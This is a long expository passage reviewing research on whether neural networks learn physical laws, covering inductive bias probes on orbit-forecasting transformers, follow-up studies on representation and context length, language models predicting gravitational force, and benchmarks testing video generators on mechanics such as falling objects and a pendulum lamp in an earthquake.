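All of these studies examined a finished network on the task it was trained for. In 2025, Vafa and his co-authors instead tested how a network learns something new. Many rules fit any small set of data, so every learner must favour some rules over others when it extrapolates, a preference called its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few measurements from an orbit will look for a rule that involves positions, speeds and masses. If a network has learned to represent these quantities, its guesses should depend on them too.

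The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps.

1. The researcher chooses the state to test for, such as the position of every disc on a board.
2. She makes up a small dataset in which the output depends only on that state, in a way she picks at random.
3. She fine-tunes a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it a little further, and records its predictions for inputs outside the dataset.
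4. She repeats this many times, with new random outputs and a fresh copy of the network each time, and looks for patterns across the repetitions.

The probe measures whether the predictions are related to each other as they would be if they depended on the state. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the outputs are random and a new input often has no right answer.

The simplest case in the paper is a lattice, a row of positions that something moves along. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes it as a frog that calls out each jump along a row of lily pads. Suppose there are three pads and the frog starts on pad 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both put it on pad 2, and "right, right" puts it on pad 3. The researcher gives each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on two other sequences, "right, stay" and "right, right,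 stay", which end on pads 2 and 3.

The table compares two learners' predictions for all four ways of labelling pads 2 and 3. One learner keeps track of the frog's position. The other counts jumps to the right and ignores jumps to the left.

| Labels of pads 2 and 3 | Sequence | Learner that tracks position | Learner that counts right jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | right / right, right, left / right, right | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
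| 0 and 1 | right / right, right, left / right, right | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| 1 and 0 | right / right, right, left / right, right | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 and 1 | right / right, right, left / right, right | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

The score for respecting state is the share of cases in which two inputs with the same state get the same prediction. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on pad 2. The learner that tracks position gives them the same prediction in all four rows and scores 1, while the counting learner does so in two rows and scores 0.5, no better than chance.

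The score for distinguishing state is 1 minus the share of comparisons in which two inputs with different states get the same prediction. We pair "right, right" with each of the other two sequences, which makes eight comparisons. The position learner gives the same prediction in four of them, only because random labels sometimes coincide, and scores 0.5, which is the best a learner can expect. The counting learner gives the same prediction in six and scores 0.25.

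Both scores are necessary because a learner that always answered 0 would respect state perfectly but distinguish no states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the two scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, and the figures below use that scale.

### Results on lily pads and Othello

The researchers tested five kinds of network on the lattice, including a transformer and several recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. All five made only legal predictions. Their probe scores were high with two or three positions but fell as the row grew to five. At that length the transformer scored lowest on both measures, with 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The best recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92. Recurrent networks may do better here because they can naturally store the position in their running summary.

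In Othello, the networks' top-ranked move was legal at least 99% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An identical transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. So by this measure, training on 20 million games didn't make the transformer more inclined to base its predictions on the state of the board.

Part of the explanation is that different boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network can predict moves without distinguishing such boards. The transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

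There is reason not to read the Othello scores too harshly. The made-up datasets give every board an unrelated random label, so one extra disc can change the answer completely, which rarely happens with real quantities. A learner that represented the board perfectly but expected similar boards to have similar labels would score lower on distinguishing states. This objection applies less to the lattice, because a hundred examples easily cover all five positions.

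The other reason is a more natural test in the same paper, in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers to report which colour had more discs. The transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training on moves had clearly taught it something useful about the board, even though its probe scores were no better than the untrained transformer's. Across all the networks, though, better probe scores went with better results on three tasks of this kind, with correlations from about 0.46 to 0.97.

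### A network that forecasts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on about 20 billion of these positions to predict the next one in a sequence.

The transformer's forecasts explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999) on systems that were not in its training data. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet would stay put. In a rollout of a hundred steps, it still beat this baseline by a factor of about 1,000.

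They then applied the inductive bias probe. The state of a planet and its star consists of their relative position, their relative velocity and their two masses. Because these quantities are continuous, two inputs almost never have exactly the same state, so the probe needs a standard for how similar the predictions should be. The standard comes from an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state directly. It trains on the same made-up datasets, in which the output is a randomly weighted sum of the state's components.

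For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the probe computes

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²],

where m is the network after fine-tuning and E is the average over a hundred datasets. The value is near zero when the two predictions always stay close together, and strongly negative when they do not. The same calculation for the oracle gives the value we would expect from a learner that uses the state. If we plot one against the other, a network that extrapolates from the Newtonian state should fall on the diagonal. The transformer did not come close. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

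Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the transformer could predict gravitational force. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were badly wrong. An oracle that copied the force from the most similar known states did well with the same number of examples.

Finally, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, which they ran on five separate samples of systems. Here r is the distance between the two bodies, and m₁ and m₂ are their masses.

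| Sample | Formula that best fits the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law all five times. None of the transformer's five formulas makes physical sense, and three don't contain the distance. The search always returns its best formula, even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so these formulas are not evidence that the network contains five theories of gravity. They change from sample to sample, which suggests that the transformer's predictions follow no simple rule.

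### Whether the network could have known the masses

The comparison was not entirely fair, because the oracle received the masses while the transformer received only positions. Whether the transformer could have worked out a mass from those positions depends on the body.

An observer can calculate a star's mass from the size and period of a planet's orbit. In units of years, solar masses and the Earth's distance from the Sun (the astronomical unit, or AU), the period T obeys T² = a³/(M + m), where a is half the long axis of the ellipse, M is the star's mass and m is the planet's. The sum M + m is almost entirely the star's mass.

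The planet's mass, however, had little effect on its orbit in the simulated systems. The heaviest planets had a thousandth of the Sun's mass and the lightest stars had half the Sun's mass, so the planet's mass could change the orbital period by at most 0.1%, and usually by far less. In a system with one planet, this effect would also be indistinguishable from that of a slightly heavier star. Astronomers measure a planet's mass by its pull on moons, spacecraft or other planets, and the simulation included none of these effects. Two planets of very different mass could therefore produce identical sequences, even though the force on one would be much greater than on the other.

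Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system the masses are fixed, so one known force is enough to calculate the others with Newton's law. But to benefit, the transformer would have had to memorise a separate constant for each of a thousand test systems. The five formulas are still weak evidence about its model of gravity, because no forecaster could have worked out the missing mass from the positions.

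The solar-system test is much stronger. Vafa and colleagues rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The transformer then had to predict a force that points at the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance, and it had been given the positions needed to work out both the direction and the distance. It had at most ten labelled points per planet, but someone who knew the law would need only one.

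They also ran a version with two bodies of similar mass, viewed from their common centre of mass. The heavier body then makes the smaller loop, so the ratio of the distances gives the ratio of the masses, and the period gives their sum. The transformer still failed, and the formula search returned m₁/eʳ. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because the bodies had at most a hundredth of the Sun's mass each and so moved very slowly. Two bodies 20 AU apart with a combined mass of 0.01 Suns take almost 900 years to complete an orbit, while a sequence of this length covers about 250 years at six-month intervals and less than ten at weekly ones. For many of these pairs, the positions would have given only a rough idea of the total mass.

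### Why nothing in the data favoured Newton

Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulations because it is small compared with the star's pull. They calculated every orbit from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, so every orbit in the training data was an exact ellipse. Kepler's rules predict such data perfectly, and Newton's law could not have reduced the training error further. This is another case of underdetermination, even though the dataset has 20 billion items.

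Real planets depart from their ellipses. Jupiter and Saturn pull on each other in a regular pattern that puts Saturn up to about 0.8 degrees ahead of or behind its expected place, over a cycle of roughly 900 years. That is about 0.13 AU, or nine times the width of the bins Vafa and colleagues used for the coordinates. In data with interactions like these, a network that had learned only ellipses would make errors that a network with Newton's law could avoid. A departure of the same kind led to the discovery of Neptune.

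Newton had evidence beyond the elliptical orbits of the planets. He showed that the force holding the Moon in its orbit also makes objects fall on Earth. Keyon Vafa told MIT that Kepler's and Newton's models predicted orbits equally well, and that Newton's contribution was ideas that carried over to new tasks. Training a network only to predict orbits doesn't reward it for finding such ideas.

The experiment therefore shows that near-perfect forecasts are no evidence that a model has learned Newton's law, which matters to anyone hoping to extract new science from a predictive model. It does not show that learning to predict can never lead a model to the law. Vafa likewise told MIT that the question was whether these systems had made that leap so far, not whether they could.

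The transformer probably had not learned Kepler's rules properly either. Placing a planet on an ellipse around the Sun requires knowing where the Sun is relative to the planet, which also gives the direction of the force. A network that clearly represented the Sun's relative position should have been able to predict the force arrows easily.

### Language models that had read Newton

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues report a test of three general-purpose language models whose training text certainly included Newton's law (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet in a simulated system, with the strength of the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the strength for the rest. The prompt described the orbit but called the force only an "outcome". Most of the results were poor. An earlier version of *What Has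 a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives the formulas that symbolic regression derived from the models' answers. The force was proportional to m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and to 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

The question was fair because answering it didn't require the masses. In the sample prompt, multiplying each of the first two known outcomes by the squared distance from the Sun gives 0.02118 and 0.02119. Anyone who noticed that this number stays the same could have filled in all the missing outcomes.

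The formulas are less informative than they look, because a formula can fit these data fairly well by giving each system roughly the right level of force and ignoring distance. There were only five systems, and the force differed more than tenfold between them but by only about a tenth within the first one. The models also had to write out 450 values in one answer, so some of the errors may be slips in a long calculation. The predictions are better evidence. They suggest that these models, among the best available in mid-2025, could state the inverse-square law but did not recognise a case of it without being told.

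### Changing how the network sees space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit transformer's failure to design choices, beginning with how it received the coordinates.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. A transformer represents each word by a list of numbers, 768 of them in this case, which are random at the start of training. The lists for neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than the lists for distant ones, and the transformer must learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

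Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well the published network had learned the bins' positions. They looked for the weighted sum of each bin's 768 numbers that came closest to its true position. The best one had an R² of about 0.86. If all bins count equally, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit plotted with these estimated positions broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The network must have had better information somewhere, since it forecast positions accurately, and later layers may have stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Still, the errors in this map help explain why a little fine-tuning was not enough to produce correct arrows.

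To find out what a good map requires, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simple waves and varied the number of training items D and the number of bins V. The quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Adding data helped less at larger scales, and longer lists of numbers hardly helped. The map was much better with 128 bins than with 7,000, but coarser bins make forecasts less precise.

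Alternatively, the network can be given the coordinates as plain numbers, so that it has no map to learn. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors grew as the network forecast from its own predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Bins limit this problem by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size tested.

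### Ellipses or forces, depending on memory

Even then the network did not settle on forces. What it learned depended on its context, the number of past positions it could use.

In Newton's physics, two positions are enough to predict the next one if we know the force at each point. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend that the star's gravity causes. Earlier positions add nothing. With a longer record, a forecaster can instead fit an ellipse to all the points and continue along it.

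Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths on elliptical orbits around a single fixed star and used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity.

| Positions in the context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As the context grew between these two lengths, the force gradually became harder to read from the network, and the ellipse became easier to read.

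The network with the long memory also made the better long-range forecasts, because a fit to a hundred points averages out small errors that a forecast from two points magnifies. In these simulations the time step was 0.2 units, so an independent error of 1 in each of the two positions becomes an error of about 7 in the estimated velocity. Along a straight line, that would put the forecast off by about 70 after fifty steps. The exact numbers differ for an orbit, but the error in velocity still makes the forecast less accurate.

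A researcher who didn't already know Newton's law would probably choose the network with the best forecasts, and would get ellipses instead of the law. Liu and colleagues describe a short context as a simple, general assumption that the future depends on the recent past. The assumption is general, but the choice of a context length of two comes from Newton's physics, where forces determine accelerations. A researcher studying an unknown system would not know whether to choose two, three or twenty.

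"Newtonian" also has a limited meaning here, because the experiments never varied the mass of the star or the planet and so leave out the part of Newton's law that says how force depends on mass. A network with a context of two sees only two positions, which are enough to calculate the planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull. That requires a change in velocity, which takes a third position to see. The network must therefore have the strength of the training star's gravity fixed in its internal numbers, and near a star twice as heavy it would apply half the correct force.

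Liu and colleagues also did not alter the force inside the network to see whether the forecast would change accordingly, and they did not repeat the inductive bias probe that the original transformer had failed. They argue that a network that has the mechanism should handle situations unlike its training data, where one that only fits curves would fail. This is plausible, but they present it as speculation and did not test it.

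*From Kepler to Newton* does show that the 2025 failure was partly due to one particular design. A transformer with no equations built in can form an internal quantity that closely tracks gravitational force. The paper's conference summary makes the stronger claim that the key is a few suitable assumptions, not more data or larger models. The evidence supports this for the choice between forces and ellipses, but the claim is too strong for the spatial map, which improved with more data according to the paper's own formula.

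### Adding physics to the training

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of nearly the same size, and tried to improve the model by adding physics. Their training set of 100,000 pairs of orbiting bodies was a hundred times smaller, so their basic model forecast much less accurately than the original. Its squared error averaged about 1.1 square AU over 128 steps and varied greatly between training runs.

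In one version, the network also had to output each planet's angular momentum during training. Angular momentum combines mass, distance and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. The forecasts didn't use these outputs, but the average error still fell to 0.14. Another version, with an added component that works with the distances and relative motions of the bodies, had an error of 0.06, compared with 0.20 for a matching network without it. When the network had to output the force, the average error rose to 4.9, although the three runs varied so widely that the increase may be due to chance.

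These gains in forecasting did not mean that the models had learned the force. Christou and colleagues fitted linear probes for acceleration to four versions, including the one with the best forecasts. The probes' errors were between 0.987 and 0.994, where 1 is the error from guessing zero every time. Even the direction of the predicted acceleration was mostly wrong. Varying masses made the task harder than Liu's, but they don't explain the errors in direction, because the direction of the pull doesn't depend on mass.

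Fine-tuning gave a somewhat better result. With 25 known forces per orbit, the basic network's arrows had an average score of 0.34 for agreement with the true directions, where 1 is perfect. A version that predicted positions relative to the star, with an extra penalty to keep its internal activity in step with the planet's motion, reached 0.54. Such scores can be misleading, because on one orbit that Christou and colleagues examined, a different model's arrows scored 0.37, while a single fixed arrow used throughout scored 0.39.

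They also gave the networks the masses and velocities as inputs. Over five training runs, the basic network's average error fell from 0.86 to 0.23, and the advantage of the angular-momentum version was well within the variation between runs. This supports the suspicion that the earlier errors came partly from missing information, and not only from learning the physics poorly.

A model with stronger built-in assumptions can recover the law itself. Vafa and colleagues cite a graph network, which represents bodies and the links between them, that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data after its designers had built in his laws of motion. Many designs are possible between a transformer with no built-in physics and a network that already contains half of Newton's theory.

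All three transformer studies also left out the gravitational pull between planets, the evidence that most clearly separates Newton's law from Kepler's laws. Liu and colleagues used one planet at a time, and Christou and colleagues built their multi-planet systems by combining independent orbits. A more decisive experiment would train a network on planets that pull on each other, then hide one and test whether the network can work out its position. Le Verrier used Newton's law to solve this problem, which can't be solved with ellipses alone.

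## Video generators and everyday mechanics

The orbit transformers received each planet's position as coordinates, but a video generator receives only pictures, so it has to find the objects before it can predict how they will move. It also trains on much more varied material, in which things fall, bounce, swing and collide. Newton's mechanics already describes simple motions like these almost perfectly, so a generator has little room to improve on science. Testing these systems can still show whether a network trained on pictures learns the laws that people found in other ways.

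### How a generator produces a video

Most current video generators use diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a video over a series of steps. During training, a separate network (an autoencoder) compresses each video into a smaller grid of numbers, z₀. Software mixes this grid with random noise ε in a proportion σ, which gives

z_σ = (1 − σ)z₀ + σε.

The generator receives the mixture and a description of the scene, usually a text prompt and a first frame. It is trained to predict the difference between the noise and the video, ε − z₀, by reducing the squared error of its predictions. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted difference at each step until a clean grid remains. The autoencoder then turns the grid back into pictures. The generator produces all the frames of a clip together. It makes a longer video by continuing from the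 end of its previous clip, a process called a rollout.

The training error doesn't refer to mass, force or gravity, but a network can lower it by finding regularities in the motion, as with the thrown ball described earlier. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) describe supporters' stronger claim that a network can't continue a video correctly unless it has learned how objects move and that they fall down rather than up.

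Motamed and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that video generators learn physics. A generator is trained on recorded video and can't intervene in the events shown, which makes it hard to separate causes from coincidences. It may also produce realistic videos by repeating common patterns from its training data.

Another difficulty is that the inputs often don't determine the motion. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. The prompt can say that the ball drops, but then the correct motion may depend more on the words than on any model of gravity. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises this doubt about a generated apple that falls as the prompt said it would.

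### Early evidence of imitation

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested video generators on a two-dimensional simulation of moving balls, in which they could set each ball's speed, size and mass. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), larger generators still failed on motions outside the range of their training videos. Their videos resembled the nearest training example, much as the table of stored pendulum periods returned the entry for the closest amplitude.

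Motamed and colleagues tested generators that companies had trained on ordinary video. Their January 2025 benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 short events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each event twice from three angles, gave the generators the beginning, and compared the five seconds they generated next with the recording. The score combines a pixel comparison with measures of where, when and how much things move. Two real recordings of the same event score 100.

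The best generator, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos, it identified Sora's as the fake 55.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Another generator's video shows an impossible sequence, although each frame looks fine on its own. Someone lowers a burning match into water, a candle appears from nowhere, and the match lights it.

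Sora lost points on Physics-IQ for a reason unrelated to physics. It often cut to another camera angle despite instructions not to, and after a cut nothing moves in the expected place. The score also compares each video with one event, so it penalises other outcomes that were equally possible. Motamed and colleagues found no significant relationship between realism and physics scores, but eight versions of six generators are too few to show that none exists.

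The video generators VideoPoet and Lumiere could start from either a single frame or several, and both scored higher with several. VideoPoet's score rose from 20.3 to 29.5, and Lumiere's rose from 19.0 to 23.0. Several frames show how things are already moving, which a single frame can't.

### Two objects under one law

Gravity is hard to measure in a generated video because nobody knows the scale or the playback speed. A ball that seems to fall too slowly might be large and far away, or the video might be in slow motion. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Principia* by comparing two objects in the same scene. If two balls fall from different heights, for example, the heights and falling times must satisfy h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)². A ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to land, whatever the scale or playback speed.

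Their benchmark, published in September 2026, uses eight such relations. Two blocks of different mass must slide down identical ramps in the same time. A hollow cylinder must roll down more slowly than a solid one of equal mass and radius. A pendulum four times as long as another must take twice as long to swing, and a spring must stretch in proportion to the weight on it. The other tests cover bouncing, balls launched from ramps, and balls that hit blocks.

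For most of the relations, Thozhiyoor and colleagues calculate two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal, and score the video by

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

If one block reaches the bottom of its ramp after 1.0 seconds and the other after 1.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. Equal times score 1. For the launched balls and the collisions, the score is the share of videos in which the correct object travels farther.

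Thozhiyoor and colleagues recorded 401 real scenes and edited the backgrounds of some to bring the total to 529. They gave six video generators the first frame of each scene and a prompt describing the experiment. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, but none scored above 0.42 on Principia.

| Test | Veo 3.1 | Omni | Cosmos 2.5, 2B | Cosmos 2.5, 14B | Wan 2.2, 5B | Wan 2.2, 14B |
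|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Falling | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Sliding blocks | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Rolling cylinders | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Launched balls | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Collisions | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Springs | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
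| Pendulums | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Veo and Omni come from Google, Cosmos from the chipmaker Nvidia and Wan from Alibaba. "2B" means two billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

The measurements are sound. Thozhiyoor and colleagues ran the same software on their real recordings, which scored between 0.88 and 1.00 depending on the test. The low averages are harder to interpret because they combine two kinds of failure: objects that don't move in the expected direction, and objects that do but break the expected relation. The software first checks each object's direction, such as downwards for a dropped ball. Videos that fail this check score 0 and stay in the average, according to the appendix, although the main text describes them as filtered out. A generator could therefore reach 0.42 by making half its objects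 hover and scoring 0.84 on the rest, or by getting the relation badly wrong every time, typically with one of the two quantities almost four times the other.

Hovering objects were common. In published examples from the smaller Cosmos model, balls hang in the air, and blocks and cylinders stay still on their ramps. The highest collision score was 0.07, whereas a generator that produced sensible collisions but picked at random which block went farther would be right about half the time. This suggests that something basic went wrong. Principia is therefore strong evidence that these generators are unreliable simulators, but weaker evidence about which relations would hold in their videos if the objects moved properly.

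Some of the high scores also need caution. Two blocks that move in step get a perfect score for sliding, even if their motion follows no physical law. Two cylinders that move in step would score at least 0.93, because the hollow one should take at most about 15% longer. Omni and the larger Wan model did best on these two tests and much worse on springs and launched balls, where the two objects have to behave differently.

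The larger model in each family scored higher overall in tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, although they write that increasing a network's size does not improve its physical consistency. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.20 in the Cosmos family and from 0.21 to 0.42 in the Wan family. The larger Cosmos model did worse at bouncing, falling and collisions, and the larger Wan model did worse at collisions, but most of these drops were small and the collision scores were close to zero anyway. With two models per family, the comparison can't show how far size would help.

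Recognising violations of physics was also hard. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed real and simulated videos to four models that answer questions about video, and asked whether the physics was right. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 66% correct. The other three scored between 50% and 55%, and guessing would give about 50%.

### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, took the opposite approach and studied one system in great detail. They simulated a lamp hanging on a rigid rod from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. The angle θ of the rod follows

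θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ,

where the primes stand for rates of change over time. The left side describes a pendulum with natural frequency ω and very slight damping ζ. On the right, u is the position of the ceiling and L is the effective length of the pendulum, so this side gives the push from the earthquake.

The researchers fine-tuned six generators on 5,206 videos made from this equation, using 91 earthquake records and 15 simulated buildings. Given a first frame and the movement of the ceiling, each generator produced 12 seconds of video. Training used only the ordinary diffusion error. Before fine-tuning, none of the six could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, in unseen cases, the lamp in videos from Wan, one of the six, was off horizontally by an average of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel.

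A small average error doesn't show which laws the motion follows, because most of the swings are small and a crude approximation would describe them well. Li and colleagues therefore wrote separate tests for effects that appear only in larger swings.

The simplest example is resonance. A lamp moves along with a slowly shaking ceiling, swings widely when the shaking matches its natural frequency, and hardly responds to very fast shaking. All six generators reproduced this.

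The next test is whether the lamp stays on a circle. A lamp on a rod of length D that moves sideways by x must rise by

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/2D.

A lamp hanging from a one-metre rod rises about 2 centimetres, or one pixel, when it swings 20 centimetres sideways. None of the inputs mention this rise. Five of the six generators passed. The sixth, SANA, made the lamp rise at the right moments but by the wrong amount.

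The hardest test is whether larger swings take longer, an effect that the exact pendulum formula predicts and the small-angle theory leaves out. A swing of 60 degrees should take 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees. Li and colleagues released the lamp without any shaking and measured what fraction of this lengthening appeared in the video, with 1 matching the formula exactly. Given two seconds of a real swing, five generators had median fractions between 0.60 and 1.32. The pass mark was 0.5 with no upper limit, so a generator that exaggerated the effect would also have passed, but these medians are reasonably close to 1.

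This result is surprising because the effect barely appears in the training videos. It makes up 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and most of that comes from the 1% of two-second segments in which the lamp swings beyond 45 degrees. In the earlier pendulum example, one large swing provided far more evidence than twenty small ones. The large swings seem to have been similarly informative here, although nobody directed the generators to them.

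To test whether the generators were copying the period from the two seconds they had just seen, Li and colleagues replaced those seconds with a false swing that ended in the same position but had the same period at every amplitude. Copying would have eliminated the lengthening of the period with amplitude, but the lengthening fell by only 2 to 20 percent of the true effect.

They also changed the earthquake halfway through a video by halving it, stopping it or swapping it for another. No training video contained an intervention like this. Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases, SANA in 27, and the other four models in 53 to 63.

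### The law, the state and the next two seconds

The results changed when Li and colleagues replaced the generators' two seconds of history with a single frame of a lamp about to be released.

| Generator | Average horizontal error (mm) | Resonance | Circular path | Longer large swings, with 2 seconds of history | Longer large swings, from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
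| Hunyuan | 22.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Helios | 24.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos | 24.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA | 62.0 | yes | no | no | no |

Only Wan still reproduced the longer duration of larger swings, and it did so with three of the four sets of random starting noise. Hunyuan's lamp stayed motionless when released at 60 degrees. But when Hunyuan was given two seconds of video of a swing ending in that same position, its lamp swung, and larger swings correctly took longer.

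Li and colleagues conclude that a generator needs three abilities to produce a correct video, each of which can fail separately: representing the physical law, inferring the current state, and carrying that state forward.

A lamp's state is its angle and how fast that angle is changing, but one frame shows only the angle. In training, the lamp always started at rest, hanging straight down, so a single picture of a lamp held out at 60 degrees was unfamiliar to the generators. When the lamp started near its usual position, all six generators nearly always made it swing.

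The generator also has to make this particular lamp swing at the right rate. Li and colleagues supplied the length as a number, but the generators' videos depended mostly on the length shown in the picture. A false length that should have changed the period by 17% changed the behaviour of the lamp in Wan's videos by about 0.3%. When a scene contained two or three objects of different lengths, each swung at its own rate, although every training video had shown only one object.

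Carrying the lamp's motion forward is difficult because the generators made the video two seconds at a time. Each new section started from the last two seconds of generated video, so any error in the lamp's position or speed carried over. When Li and colleagues substituted true frames at each join, the horizontal error fell by 61–76%. When they froze those frames to show the lamp's position but no movement, the error grew roughly tenfold.

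*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenes, gives some support for treating these as separate problems. A generator must read the quantities written on the first frame, then choose the formula that applies or show where an object will be at a given time, and finally generate the whole motion. Seedance 2.0 was the best video generator, averaging 0.473 out of 1 overall but only 0.315 for the full motion. Most of the generators scored lower when different laws applied to successive parts of the motion, as when a ball rolls down a ramp and then flies off the end, where its speed leaving the ramp must also be its speed at the start of the flight.

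The formula part of *Apple-π* is less useful, because a generator has to write its answer legibly in a video. Wan scored 0.009 on this part, but a system with an excellent model of falling objects could do just as badly if it couldn't draw letters.

Brief events were a weakness even after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. The model mostly got the double pendulum right, but when the rocking block hit the floor, it lost only 31% as much speed as it should have. Starting from true frames did not fix this. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the lengthening of a swing affects every cycle, whereas an impact is over almost at once.

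### Whether the two studies conflict

*Principia* appears to show that video generators don't follow the laws of mechanics, while the lamp study appears to show that they do. Differences in what the generators were given explain part of the conflict. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave each generator a prompt and a single frame showing objects that had not yet been released. With the same kind of input, five of the six fine-tuned generators failed the hardest lamp test. A ball that hovers in *Principia* may therefore mean that the generator failed to infer the state of the scene, as with Hunyuan's frozen lamp, so a low score doesn't prove that the generator hasn't learned the law.

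But the released generators do not seem to have learned the laws before fine-tuning. Without it, none of Li's six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. This may be partly because the test used small pictures on a black background, unlike ordinary video. Still, in *Principia*, where the pictures were more natural, the larger Wan model scored only 0.52 on pendulums, and in one example its pendulums swung to the middle and hovered there.

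In the lamp study, Li and colleagues also trained two other models on the same 5,206 videos, without any earlier training on general video. With two seconds of history, both learned that larger swings take longer, and their errors were about half of Wan's. The videos were therefore enough to teach this, so Wan's success is no evidence that it had already learned the effect from the internet.

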